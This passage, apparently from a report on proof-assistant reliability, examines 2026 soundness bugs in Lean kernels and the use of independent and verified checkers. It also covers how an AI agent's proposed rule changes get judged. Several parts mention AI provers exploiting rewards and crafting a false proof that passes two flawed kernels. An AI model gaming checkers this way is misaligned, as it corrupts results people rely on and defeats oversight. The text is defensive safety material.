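De Moura's argument is convincing for a judge who receives a proof from a stranger, because the kernel checks the exported text the same way whether a metaprogram, a person or other software wrote it. Restricting metaprograms would also hamper authors, since tactics are metaprograms and authors often write their own for a particular project. The proposal makes more sense as a way to protect the computer that builds the proof. A file without custom metaprograms is safer to build whether or not the kernel has bugs, though a sandbox gives much of the same protection and lets authors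 keep their metaprograms.

### Hales on Lean's reliability

By the autumn, mathematicians were asking how much they could still trust a result "checked in Lean". On Xena, Buzzard argues that Lean code is an important signal once somebody has run the right tests on it. He rejects two extreme views. One is that a paper with Lean code is definitely correct, because that is how Lean works. The other is that the check means little, because Lean has had a soundness bug and may have more, and AI systems exploit whatever they are rewarded for.

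Hales took up the question in October, in a guest post on Terence Tao's blog. Hales values mathematics most for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability" in support of science and civilisation. The question is also pressing because so much formal proof is on its way. Hales mentions a project, announced in September, to translate all known mathematics into formal code. Its founder asks people to imagine the next trillion lines.

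Hales first assesses Lean's rules, relying on Werner's 1997 paper, described earlier, which also translates standard set theory into the kind of type theory that Lean uses. Werner's translation of the type theory into set theory would turn any contradiction in the type theory into a contradiction in the extended set theory, which specialists have studied for decades without finding one.

The bugs of 2026 don't undermine this argument. De Moura describes the Collatz bug as a mistake in the implementation, not in Lean's theory, and the developers could fix the other kernel bugs in the same way, by correcting a program that didn't follow the rules. A contradiction in the rules would be much worse. Every correct kernel would accept a proof of False, so comparing kernels wouldn't reveal the problem, and the only remedy would be to change the rules and recheck every proof. Werner's result is a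 reason to think the rules contain no contradiction, but a kernel can still accept a false proof because a programmer left out a check, which was the usual cause in July and August.

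## Several checkers, and checkers proved correct

If a kernel accepts a false proof because it lacks a check, a second kernel that has the check will reject the proof. People therefore recheck proofs with an independent checker, a kernel that someone else wrote for the same rules. Since October 2026, Lean has also included verified checkers, which are kernels mathematically proved to accept only valid proofs.

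### What a second kernel adds

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of two kernels has a 1 percent chance of containing an exploitable flaw. If the flaws are independent, meaning that a flaw in one kernel makes a flaw in the other no more likely, the chance that both have one is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, so adding the second kernel makes a failure 100 times less likely.

The benefit shrinks quickly if flaws tend to occur together. Correlation measures this tendency on a scale from 0, when the flaws are independent, to 1, when either both occur or neither does. If two flaws each have probability p, with correlation r, the probability of both is p² + r × p × (1 − p). With p = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the probability is 0.0001 + 0.00099 = 0.00109, or about 1 in 900.

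| Correlation | Chance that both kernels are flawed | Chance that the second is flawed if the first is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 5,000 | 2% |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 900 | 11% |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 200 | about 50% |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100% |

Nobody knows the real figures for Lean's kernels. The calculation also overstates the danger in one respect, because two flawed kernels fail together only if both accept the same false proof.

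Copied code is the most obvious reason for checkers to share bugs. Mario Carneiro based lean4lean directly on the official C++ kernel, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it is "not really an independent implementation" and probably has some of the same bugs. Lean4lean did share the bug behind the false Collatz disproof.

Kernels written from scratch can still share errors. They all implement the same rules, so any contradiction in the rules would affect every kernel. Some rules are also hard to implement, so different programmers may make the same mistake.

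The third source is a prover that tailors its proof to both kernels. The calculation treats flaws as accidents, but a prover that can run both kernels can keep trying until one proof passes both. The Collatz proof passed two kernels with unrelated bugs. A second kernel therefore protects much better against an honest mistake than against a determined attacker, although the attacker still needs two flaws that work together.

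### The Lean Kernel Arena

Lean's developers responded to the bugs of 2026 partly by encouraging people to write more kernels. The Lean Kernel Arena runs them all on the same tests and publishes the results. Breitner listed five checkers there in February 2026. By December there were 36, written in languages including Rust, Haskell, Python, Fortran, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. Some are versions of the same program.

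In late November the suite had 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases where either answer is acceptable. A checker can also decline a test that uses a feature it doesn't support. The Arena ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, and then by speed.

Nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, and six of those nine accepted the same one, which involves nested types. Judging by their names, those six include two pairs of closely related programs, but the overlap still suggests that kernel authors tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. One of the six is written in Vow, a programming language designed for AI agents. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but it accepted two invalid proofs.

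The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean rejected all 97 invalid proofs. This is weaker evidence of correctness than it may seem, because developers add tests for bugs they have just fixed. In February, the official kernel and two others had passed every test in the suite, even though the official kernel contained the Collatz bug at the time.

According to slides from Lean's developers, disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither kernel would catch alone. A disagreement can have several causes, however, and somebody has to work out which one applies:

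- One kernel may have accepted an invalid proof, which is a soundness bug.
- One kernel may have rejected a valid proof. lean4lean rejected a large test called `navier-stokes-euler`, which the official kernel accepts. The cause may be lean4lean's limit on the number of steps. Five modules of the Riemann hypothesis proof hit that limit when Sutherland checked them, and they passed once the limit was higher.
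- The kernels may differ on a detail that isn't known to affect soundness. In two corner cases about universe levels, the official kernel and lean4lean reject what nanoda and con-leche, one of the new verified kernels, accept.

Agreement is harder to interpret. Several kernels may accept a proof because it is valid or because they share a flaw, and running them again can't show which.

### What it means to prove a checker correct

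Tests cover only the mistakes somebody thought of. In a paper that Broekhoff reproduces, Carneiro points out that soundness bugs are rare and usually occur where the developer never considered that something could go wrong. A correctness proof covers every possible input, including those nobody imagined. It has to show that the rules prove only true statements, that the kernel's algorithm accepts only what the rules allow, and that the running program implements the algorithm correctly.

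**The rules have a model.** A model is an interpretation of the system under which everything provable is true. For Hofstadter's system, the interpretation was addition. For Lean, it uses sets:

1. Each type stands for a set, and each term of that type stands for an element of the set. The type `A → B` stands for the set of functions from the set for A to the set for B.
2. A true proposition stands for a set with one element, and a false one for the empty set. This also makes all proofs of a proposition equal, as Lean requires.
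3. For every rule, one proves that if the rule gives a term the type T, the corresponding element belongs to the set for T.
4. The proposition False stands for the empty set. A proof of False would have to stand for an element of that set, and there isn't one.

Lean's universe levels require very large sets. In 2019 Carneiro proved that Lean's rules, as they were then, are consistent if standard set theory remains consistent when we add any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. Inaccessible cardinals are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual operations. A weaker assumption would not be enough, because we can build models of those set theories in Lean.

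Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, proved that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers is provable in Lean exactly when it is provable in set theory with such cardinals. Mathematicians can express the Riemann hypothesis in this form, so someone who trusts that set theory doesn't need a separate reason to trust Lean's rules for a proof of it.

**The algorithm follows the rules.** A real kernel takes shortcuts that the rules on paper don't mention, such as storing earlier results. One has to prove that the algorithm accepts only proofs the rules allow. Most of the bugs of July and August were cases where it accepted a proof the rules don't allow. Completeness is the separate property that the algorithm accepts every proof the rules allow. Lean's kernel isn't complete, as described earlier, but that doesn't affect soundness.

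**The compiled program follows the algorithm.** A compiler turns the source code into machine code, which relies on a runtime and often on a library for large numbers. The overflowing reference counter was a fault at this level, and no proof about the kernel's source code would have revealed it.

### Five verified checkers compared

The five main projects cover different parts of this chain:

| Checker | What its authors have proved or aim to prove | What one still has to trust | Status |
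|---|---|---|---|
| lean4lean | Lean's rules are sound, and its algorithm follows them | a set theory; Lean's compiler and runtime | in use as a checker; proof not yet published in full |
| con-leche | whatever its algorithm accepts has a model in set theory | that set theory; Lean's compiler and runtime | included in Lean since October 2026 |
| con-ron | its Rust code follows con-leche's algorithm | con-leche's proof; the tool that translates Rust into Lean; Rust's compiler | included in Lean since October 2026 |
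| Candle | every theorem its machine code produces is valid in higher-order logic | a set theory; the processor | complete since 2022 |
| MetaRocq | its algorithm accepts exactly the proofs that its description of Rocq's rules allows | that those rules are sound; the route to machine code | published for most of Rocq's kernel |

Every proof in the table also relies on the proof assistant that checked it.

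Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and colleagues wrote Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. Their theorem covers all three gaps because it is about the machine code itself. HOL Light's small kernel made the verification much easier. Candle can't check Lean proofs, however.

MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, assumes that Rocq's rules are sound and concentrates on the algorithm that checks proofs against them. The version that Matthieu Sozeau, Yannick Forster and colleagues published in 2025 has a checker that is both sound and complete, but it doesn't support some features of Rocq, including the module system. While proving completeness, they found a case in which Rocq's own kernel rejected a valid proof.

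Carneiro has worked on lean4lean for several years. In October 2026, de Moura expected its verification to be complete within a few months. In early December, Breitner mentioned rumours that the theory was finished but not yet published because only AI had finished it. A proof that lean4lean is correct would be especially useful because its code follows the official kernel closely, so verifying it should expose mistakes the two share.

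### How Claude and Breitner made con-leche

Lean4lean's theory was unfinished and people were finding new kernel bugs, so Breitner looked for a quicker route. On July 30, 2026, he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it justified each step. Whenever the program simplified an expression, it would also prove in set theory that the old and new expressions stood for the same set. Whenever it assigned a type to a term, it would prove that the term's set was an element of the type's set. Every accepted proof would then come with a justification in a simpler logic, so nobody would have to prove the program itself correct.

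After a few weeks, this checker could check a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use because it had to handle large statements about sets and recheck facts that an ordinary kernel can assume. For example, when an ordinary kernel applies a function to an input, the typing rules already guarantee that the input has the right type. Knowing only which set the result belongs to doesn't guarantee this, so this checker had to check it again.

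Breitner abandoned the approach but kept a tool that came out of it, `lean-inductive-models`. It takes any inductive type that Lean accepts and constructs an equivalent from five very basic types, with proofs that the usual computation rules hold. Paulson had argued that a proof assistant should construct inductive types instead of postulating them, and the tool shows that much of this can be done inside Lean.

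Breitner then turned to con-leche, a checker with a single proof that covers all inputs, so the running program needn't justify each step. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's heavy supervision, and they were ready by mid-October. According to de Moura, the proof shows that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. This theorem combines the first two parts of the chain and rules out every programming mistake in the checker that could let in a proof of False, assuming that the compiled program does what its source code specifies.

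con-ron addresses that last assumption. Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust and then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The two programs share an algorithm, so they don't provide two independent opinions about the rules. But they use different compilers and runtimes, and a compiler bug that affects one is very unlikely to affect the other in the same way.

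A verified checker can still fail to give an answer. The versions of con-leche and con-ron included with Lean 4.36 declined the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because they didn't support one of its inductive types. A newer version of con-leche supported that type and accepted all 1,468,418 declarations.

### Using the old kernel to vouch for the new one

The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, which looks circular. People wanted con-leche because they no longer fully trusted the official kernel, and if that kernel can accept false proofs, this proof could be one of them.

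For this to cause harm, several things would have to go wrong:

1. con-leche has a flaw that lets it accept a false theorem.
2. Its correctness proof is therefore invalid, and it gets past the official kernel by exploiting a bug there.
3. Later, someone submits a false theorem that exploits con-leche's flaw.

An ordinary programming mistake in con-leche would normally block its correctness proof. For a proof to be accepted despite such a mistake, it would have to trigger a kernel bug, and the kernel bugs found so far required deliberately constructed input. Claude wrote the proof, so one can't entirely rule this out. But it is a single public proof that people can examine for as long as they like, whereas relying directly on the official kernel means trusting it again with every new submission.

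Other kernels can also recheck the proof. The Arena has a test called `con-leche`, which appears to be the checker's own code and correctness proof. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all accept it. nanoda doesn't use the official kernel's code or Lean's runtime, so we no longer rely on one program to check the correctness proof. con-leche also accepts the test, but this is weak evidence because a checker that accepts false proofs might also accept a false proof of its own correctness.

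Even after rechecking, the proof still depends on Lean's rules. If those rules were inconsistent, every correct Lean kernel would accept a proof that con-leche is reliable, whether or not it is. The proof also assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because of Gödel's second theorem, which a later section covers. A person still has to read the formal statement of con-leche's theorem to confirm that it matches its description.

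The circularity is therefore a reason not to treat con-leche as certain. The proof is still useful, because readers can examine one theorem and a few assumptions instead of having to establish that thousands of lines of code are right in every case.

### DeMillo and Lipton's endless regress

The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton think that adding checkers doesn't address the real problem. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which mathematicians read, criticise and reuse its proof. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, November 2026) applies this argument to OpenAI's 722 papers. It argues in part that the checking never ends, because each checker must itself be checked.

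They write that to accept one of the papers with a Lean proof, a mathematician must trust the language model's reasoning, the translation of that reasoning into Lean, the Lean compiler and the engineers who wrote the kernel. Someone would also have to check the C++ compiler and operating system beneath the kernel. They conclude that if people cannot trace every link in this chain, the proof is only "a dogmatic assertion wrapped in a compiler script".

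They support this with an attack that Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described in 1984. It shows that reading a program's source code isn't enough:

1. An attacker changes a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the program that handles logins.
2. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code could see this change. The attacker therefore adds another, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a compiler.
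3. The attacker builds the compiler once and then deletes both changes from the source code.
4. The source code is now clean, but every compiler built from it with the infected one is infected too.

A compiler could do the same to a proof checker by recognising the kernel's source code and producing a program that accepts one particular false proof. Reading the source code or proving it correct would not reveal this.

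Thompson's attack is a sound argument against relying on a single compiler, but it works less well against several. The security researcher David A. Wheeler later developed a test that builds the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler and compares the final results bit by bit. Using con-leche and con-ron together applies a similar idea to checkers. An attacker would have to infect both Lean's compiler and Rust's, make each recognise a differently written checker, and get both checkers to accept the same false proof. Candle's theorem covers the machine code directly, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it, although the proof assistant that checked the theorem was also a compiled program.

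Two of the links on DeMillo and Lipton's list don't need to be trusted: the model's reasoning and its translation of that reasoning into Lean. The kernel checks only the finished proof term, so if either link fails, the kernel will reject the result or the model will have found a different valid proof. The translation of the theorem's statement does need to be trusted, as DeMillo and Lipton argue separately, and Buzzard's examination of the same papers supports them.

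DeMillo and Lipton also write that nanoda failed to catch the false Collatz disproof "due to shared architectural blind spots". They cite Paulson, who reported that nanoda was fooled but didn't claim that the programs shared a flaw. According to de Moura, nanoda's bug was unrelated to the official kernel's, which contradicts DeMillo and Lipton's explanation. Their description would fit lean4lean better.

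Their argument from OpenAI's withdrawals is no stronger. As Xena notes, the three papers that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code, so the errors in them weren't failures of a checker. Treating those errors as evidence that the automated process is unreliable is fair only as a point about AI-written papers.

Their criticism of Lean's publicity is better founded. Lean's home page said that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness", but the summer's bugs showed that keeping a kernel small is not enough to guarantee this.

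DeMillo and Lipton are right that every check relies on something unchecked, but that doesn't make all checks equally weak. Someone who uses nanoda, con-leche and con-ron together still has to trust Lean's rules and the hardware, but no longer has to trust any single compiler or kernel author. Human review has the same problem, since somebody could always ask who checked the referee. DeMillo and Lipton accept that mathematical knowledge is always tentative, so they are asking for more certainty from software than they expect from people.

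A milder version of the worry is harder to answer. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes claims that Lean has verified, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He wouldn't claim to know a result is true without studying it and becoming personally convinced. Lean is a better authority than most because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. But repeating it, even with many more kernels, doesn't help a person understand why the theorem is true.

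### What rechecking costs

For a project the size of Mathlib, which has about 2.5 million lines, a second opinion is now cheap. According to de Moura, con-leche checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* compares the kernels by estimating processor time from the number of instructions they execute, without counting any gain from running in parallel:

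| Kernel | Processor time for Mathlib | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| nano-lean, the fastest | 1 minute | 5.0 GB |
| con-ron | 10 minutes | 4.2 GB |
| nanoda | 16 minutes | 5.9 GB |
| con-leche | 17 minutes | 4.9 GB |
| official kernel | 34 minutes | 9.9 GB |
| lean4lean | 40 minutes | 9.9 GB |

con-leche takes half as long as the official kernel, so its correctness proof hasn't made it slow.

DeMillo and Lipton also warn that a false lemma in a shared library could corrupt everything built on it. The danger is real, and it grows as AI systems add lemmas that nobody reads. But Mathlib stores its proofs, so after repairing a kernel, developers can recheck the whole library within minutes and find any proof that depended on the fault, which nobody can do with the ordinary mathematical literature.

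Larger projects are harder to check. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines of Lean and takes up 61.6 gigabytes when exported. con-leche checked it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, but used 64 threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory. External kernels can't yet handle the repository for the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, the project of more than 50 million lines mentioned earlier.

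Memory is probably a large part of the problem. If memory use grows in proportion to the number of lines, 50 million lines would need around 150 gigabytes, and a billion lines about 3 terabytes. Until external kernels can recheck only what has changed, the largest AI-written projects will be the hardest to check independently.

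## Changing the rules safely: new definitions, new rules and new versions

The rules used to check proofs keep changing. Each definition adds an equation that later proofs can use, authors want new rules that shorten their proofs, and Lean's developers publish a new version almost every month. Any of these changes could allow a false theorem to be proved.

### Derivable and admissible rules

Take a formal system whose formulas are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its only axiom is 0, and its only rule is "from n, infer n + 2". The theorems are the even numbers.

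Suppose we want to add the rule "from n, infer n + 4". This rule is derivable because we can replace any use of it with two steps of the old rule, from n to n + 2 and then to n + 4.

The rule "from n + 2, infer n", for any n from 0 upwards, is not derivable. If we start from 3, the old rule gives us 5, 7 and so on, and the axiom gives us the even numbers, but we can't reach 1. Adding the rule is still harmless. Every theorem is even, so 3 never appears in a proof, and the new rule only takes us from one even number to another, which was already a theorem. The rule therefore adds no theorems, which makes it admissible.

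If we add 5 as an axiom, the downward rule is no longer admissible, even though the rule itself has not changed. It turns 5 into 3 and then 3 into 1, and the system could prove neither 3 nor 1 without it.

| Rule | With axiom 0 | With axioms 0 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| from n, infer n + 4 | derivable | derivable |
| from n + 2, infer n | admissible but not derivable | not admissible, since it yields 3 and 1 |

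We show that a rule is derivable by writing down the steps that replace it, and those steps remain available however many axioms we add. Our proof that the downward rule was admissible instead used a fact about all theorems of the system, and a new axiom can make that fact false. We therefore have to recheck an admissible rule whenever we extend the system, unless we add only other admissible rules, which leave the set of theorems unchanged.

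RAT steps in SAT certificates are admissible in the same way, so a RAT checker tests each step's side condition against all the current clauses.

### When a definition is safe

A definition adds a symbol to the language, so it always leads to new theorems that mention that symbol, but it should not make any new theorems provable in the old language. An enlarged system that meets this condition is called a conservative extension of the old one. Because False is a statement in the old language, a conservative extension of a consistent system is also consistent.

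Ordinary definitions are conservative because we can eliminate them. Suppose we add a symbol d to arithmetic, with the definition d(x) = x + x. In any proof that uses d, we can replace each d(t) with t + t. Every use of the definition then becomes t + t = t + t, which the old system proves. If the last line didn't mention d, the result is a proof of that line in the old system.

This doesn't work for the "definition" f(x) = f(x) + 1, because the right-hand side contains f again. It also leads straight to a contradiction:

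1. f(0) = f(0) + 1, by the definition.
2. 0 = 1, by subtracting f(0) from both sides.

Kernels therefore impose side conditions on definitions. HOL Light's kernel rejects a name that is already in use, since defining c as 0 and later as 1 would also give 0 = 1. It rejects a right-hand side with a stray variable, since g(x) = y would make g(0) equal to both 0 and 1. The right-hand side also can't contain the new symbol, because the symbol doesn't exist yet. For a new type, the kernel requires a theorem that the type will have at least one element, because HOL Light's logic assumes that every type has one.

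Lean's kernel also checks an ordinary definition before adding its name, so a definition that refers to itself uses a name the kernel hasn't yet added. The elaborator therefore has to translate a recursive function into a form without self-reference, and it can't do this for f.

Milawa, a theorem prover by Jared Davis, accepts recursive definitions directly but requires a proof that they terminate. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, give the example of a function that tests whether an item occurs in a list. It compares the item with the first entry and, if they differ, calls itself on the rest of the list. The author has to supply a measure, in this case the length of the list, and prove two facts about it:

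- The measure is always an ordinal. Ordinals include the natural numbers and some infinite numbers, and no sequence of them can decrease for ever.
- The measure decreases at every recursive call. Here it does, because the rest of a list is shorter than the whole.

No measure works for f. To compute f(x), one has to compute f(x) again, and the measure of x can't be smaller than itself.

Termination guarantees that some function satisfies the equation. Requiring it is stricter than necessary, since this also rules out h(x) = h(x), which every function satisfies.

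In Lean, declaring a data type changes the rules more visibly, because the kernel generates a new induction principle for the type. As ammkrn explains in *The Secret Life of Inductive Types*, this principle comes with a list of computation rules. For the natural numbers, one rule gives a recursive function's value at zero, and the other gives its value at n + 1 in terms of its value at n. The positivity check is one of the side conditions that keep these new rules safe. The false Collatz disproof got through because another check was missing.

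One reason to construct data types from existing ones is that the result is a conservative extension from the start. Paulson notes that for most of the twentieth century logicians assumed as few axioms as they could and derived everything else, possibly because they feared more paradoxes like Russell's.

### How Milawa replaces its own checker

Proofs that use only basic rules are very long. In Milawa, the termination proof for the list function above takes up 3.4 million pairs, the basic units of data in the programming language Lisp. Davis and Magnus Myreen wanted the kernel to accept larger steps without making users trust more code.

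Milawa's kernel has 1,700 lines of Lisp, and the first 800 define its original proof checker. Milawa's logic is also a simple programming language, so users can define the checker as a function in the logic and prove theorems about it. They can also define a different checker in the same language and submit it to the kernel as a replacement.

For example, suppose the user wants a single step that turns "A or B" into "B or A". The original checker has no such rule, but it allows "not A or A" for any A. It also has a rule called cut, which infers "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". Together they give a derivation:

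1. A or B (given).
2. not A or A (allowed for any A).
3. B or A (cut on lines 1 and 2, with A in place of C).

The new rule is derivable, but the kernel won't use it until the user has proved that it is safe. The process has five steps:

1. The user writes a builder, a function that takes a proof of "A or B" and returns a full proof of "B or A" by adding the lines above.
2. The user proves that the builder's output is well formed, has the right conclusion, and passes the original checker whenever the input does.
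3. The user defines a new checker that accepts the single step as well as all the old ones.
4. The user proves the fidelity claim, which states that whenever the new checker accepts a proof, there exists a proof of the same formula that the original checker accepts. The checker in force at the time has to accept this argument.
5. The user gives the command `switch`. If the kernel has already accepted the fidelity claim as a theorem, it uses the new checker from then on. Otherwise it refuses.

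After the switch, nobody has to run the builder. It is enough to know that the long proof exists.

The fidelity claim covers every possible list of axioms, including lists nobody has written yet, so definitions that a user adds to Milawa later can't make an installed checker unsafe. A checker that included the number system's downward rule would fail the test, because for the list containing 0 and 5 it would accept 3, which has no proof under the old rules.

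Milawa goes through this process ten times, each time adding rules that the previous checker can justify at reasonable length. The first new checker, called level 2, adds 26 rules. The proof of its fidelity claim uses only the original rules, involves 4,188 theorems and fills 1.7 gigabytes. By level 11, one step can apply a whole sequence of Milawa's tactics. Davis and Myreen had the system prove the same theorem at each level:

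| Checker | What it adds | Size of the proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | the original rules | construction failed after using more than 25 GB | none |
| Level 2 | basic rules for "or" and "not" | 8,289 million pairs | 31,451 seconds |
| Level 4 | groundwork for later tactics | 1,117 million pairs | 2,816 seconds |
| Level 7 | splitting a goal into cases | 222 million pairs | 1,874 seconds |
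| Level 9 | rewriting with equations | 129 million pairs | 440 seconds |
| Level 11 | all remaining tactics | 27 million pairs | 163 seconds |

From level 2 to level 11, the proof shrank by a factor of about 300, and checking time fell from almost nine hours to under three minutes. The gains depend on the theorem, since a proof that never splits into cases doesn't benefit from a rule for splitting into cases. In principle, every level proves the same theorems, so the method can make proofs shorter but can't justify an axiom that makes new theorems provable.

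### How far Milawa's soundness proof reaches

Proving a fidelity claim shows that a new checker is as reliable as the original, which doesn't help if the original is faulty. Davis and Myreen therefore used a separate proof assistant, HOL4, to prove three things: Milawa's logic is sound, the kernel's source code follows that logic, and Jitawa, the Lisp runtime they wrote for Milawa, executes the code correctly. Together, these results show that the kernel can never accept a false statement when it runs on Jitawa, however anyone uses `switch`. The theorem covers the system down to 8,200 lines of x86 machine code.

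It also closes a gap between the checker defined in the logic and the compiled program that the kernel runs. The fidelity claim is about the defined checker, so it would not apply to the program if the two differed. Milawa's kernel produces the program from the same definition, and the proof about Jitawa covers the compilation. Lean's native evaluation also widens the rules by letting compiled code settle statements, but no comparable theorem supports it.

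*Computational Reflection, Theorem Provers and Verification* (slides by Myreen, 2019) lists the conditions on the theorem about Jitawa. The theorem allows the program to stop with an error message. The computer must have enough memory, and its input and output must work as the proof assumes. The theorem covers only runs that end, so it doesn't rule out false output from a run that never ends.

Users must also trust HOL4 and the few hundred lines of C and assembly code that start the program, and they must trust that the processor behaves as its mathematical model describes. They don't have to trust Milawa's user interface, which lets an author skip proofs and add arbitrary axioms while working, because the verified kernel rechecks everything afterwards.

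This assurance makes Milawa slower. Going through all the levels takes five days on Jitawa, about eight times as long as on a fast, unverified Lisp system.

### A new version is a change of rules

Lean has no `switch` command, but installing a new version can have a similar effect. The release list in Lean (2026) has 16 finished versions from January to mid-November 2026. Most of their changes concern the editor, the libraries and the tactics, but some affect which proofs the kernel accepts.

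The release notes for version 4.33.0, from August, list 208 changes, including 12 in a section on kernel soundness and robustness (Lean, 2026). Several of these make the kernel stricter. For example, it now rejects names that contain `_nested`. A stricter check like this can't let in a false theorem, but it can break valid proofs. A valid proof that happened to use such a name would have passed in July and failed in August.

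The same version also made new theorems provable. `Float` is Lean's type for decimal numbers as computers store them, with rounding. Before version 4.33.0, it had no logical content, so the kernel could prove almost nothing about it. The new version gave it a mathematical model, and the kernel can now prove by computation that 0.1 + 0.2 is not 0.3. That statement could already be written in the old language, so the new version isn't a conservative extension of the old one.

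The developers tested the model against how computers actually calculate, and there is no reason to think it is wrong. But it could still conflict with an axiom that an author added earlier, such as one stating that 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3. Nothing in the old version contradicted that axiom, whereas in the new version it yields False. As with the axiom 5, two additions that are each safe alone can be unsafe together, so a judge who permits a custom axiom should reconsider it after every update.

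The kernel also now stops checking a deeply nested proof at a fixed depth, which the author can raise. It used to stop when it ran out of a certain kind of memory, so the same proof could pass on one computer and fail on another.

A new version can also build a different proof from the same source text. This is how the one-line theorem from Artificial Wasteland came to depend on `Classical.choice`.

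A judge should therefore pin the versions, which means fixing exactly which release of Lean and which copy of Mathlib a proof has to work with. Lean projects do this in small configuration files kept with the source code. The judge should also record which kernels accepted the proof, in which versions and on which date, because the result can depend on the version. A week-old copy of nanoda accepted the false Collatz disproof, but the current one did not.

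Pinning conflicts with security, however, because an old kernel keeps its old bugs, and de Moura advises users to keep their kernels current. The judge can pin a version and still use current kernels by building the project once with the pinned version, keeping the exported proof, and rechecking it with newer kernels as they appear. Most changes in a new version don't affect the recheck, because it doesn't run the source text through the new elaborator.

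### Lean's unwritten rules and the kernel renovation

To tell whether an update fixes a bug or changes the rules, people need a description of the rules that is separate from the program. Lean doesn't have a complete one. Carneiro's 2019 description covers an earlier version of Lean, whose kernel did not yet support nested inductive types directly. When two kernels disagree about an unusual case, there may be no document to show which is right. Thomas, the metaprogrammer who bet that experts would quickly expose a false proof, would like Lean's type theory to be something a person could write down, rather than whatever the kernel accepts.

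Breitner considers the worries about nested types exaggerated. He always found the theory behind the kernel's treatment of them plausible, and thinks bugs are more likely in the program's bookkeeping. His verified checker, con-leche, also makes the missing description of the rules less dangerous, because everything it accepts has a model in set theory.

In 2026 Lean's developers began the Kernel Logic Renovation, which changes Lean's logic to make checkers easier to write. De Moura reports that Arthur Adjedj is carrying out the plan and had submitted several changes by mid-October. Breitner reviews them, makes the same changes in con-leche, and repairs con-leche's correctness proof to confirm that the renovation introduces no new flaws. Adjedj is also working on even simpler kernels, partly so that people can validate the kernels' specifications more easily.

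Repairing the proof is a real test. If a changed rule made it possible to prove False, nobody could complete the repair, short of exploiting a bug in the kernel that checks it. The test is weaker than Milawa's in three ways:

- It establishes that the changed rules have a model, not that they prove the same theorems as before. A change could add new theorems and still pass.
- The correctness proof is about con-leche. A programmer could make a mistake when writing the same change in the official kernel.
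- Milawa's kernel refuses to switch until the proof is finished, while in Lean the order depends on the people who review and release the changes.

### Metamath's rules in plain text

Metamath, a system that Norman Megill began in the 1990s, avoids much of this problem by keeping the axioms and rules out of the program. Its checker essentially knows how to substitute expressions for variables and compare the results. Everything else is in a text file, including the rule that infers Q from P and "P implies Q". In set.mm, Metamath's main library, that rule takes three lines:

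`min $e |- ph $.`
`maj $e |- ( ph -> ps ) $.`
`ax-mp $a |- ps $.`

Here `ph` and `ps` stand for any formulas, `$e` marks a premise, and `$a` marks something that the checker accepts without proof. Readers can find the rules in the `$a` lines and compare two versions of the file to see what changed. Because a checker needs little logic, people have written many of them in different programming languages, and some checkers are only a few hundred lines long. An update to a checker may fix a bug, but it isn't supposed to change the rules.

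An author can also prove a statement that has premises, and later proofs can use it as a single step. Such a statement is a derivable rule, because the file contains the steps that justify it. A rule that is only admissible can't enter the library this way. Someone would have to declare it with `$a`, where every reader can see it.

Definitions, which also use `$a`, are the weak point. The basic checker would accept f(x) = f(x) + 1 just as it would accept a harmless abbreviation. set.mm's maintainers therefore use separate software to test the side conditions on nearly all definitions, and they have justified the few exceptions by hand. Anyone who relies on the library has to trust that extra check or read the definitions. Metamath also lacks the built-in computation that keeps many Lean proofs short.

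### Judging a change proposed by an AI agent

An AI agent that writes long proofs has good reasons to propose faster checkers, new rules and new definitions. A flawed proposal could affect every later proof, so it needs at least as much care as a theorem. What the agent has to prove depends on the kind of change:

| Proposed change | What the agent must prove |
|---|---|
| A rule or checker that shortens proofs | for every list of axioms, whatever the new checker accepts has a proof under the old rules |
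| A definition | the symbol is new, and the old system proves that something satisfies the definition |
| A stricter check | nothing, but the judge should rerun stored proofs to find valid ones that it rejects |
| An axiom or rule that adds theorems | that the enlarged system is consistent if some named theory is |

In the last case, a proof can't settle whether to accept the change. A consistent system can still prove false statements, so the judge has to decide whether the new axiom is permitted, as with any other axiom. The next section explains the difficulties an agent faces if it argues that a rule is safe because the system it already uses is trustworthy.

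The judge can then handle the proposal in four steps:

1. **Write the claim.** The judge, not the agent, states what needs proving in a challenge file and includes both the old and the new rules in full. An agent that writes its own claim could prove something weaker.
2. **Check the proof under the old rules.** The old checker and at least one independent checker must accept it before anyone uses the new rule. A faulty checker that accepts everything would also accept a proof of its own reliability.
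3. **Build and test the program.** The judge compiles the new checker from the source code that the theorem describes and runs it on stored proofs and on proofs known to be invalid, such as those in the Lean Kernel Arena.
4. **Install the change.** The judge does this from an account that the agent can't use, records the new version, and keeps the old one so that people can recheck earlier results.

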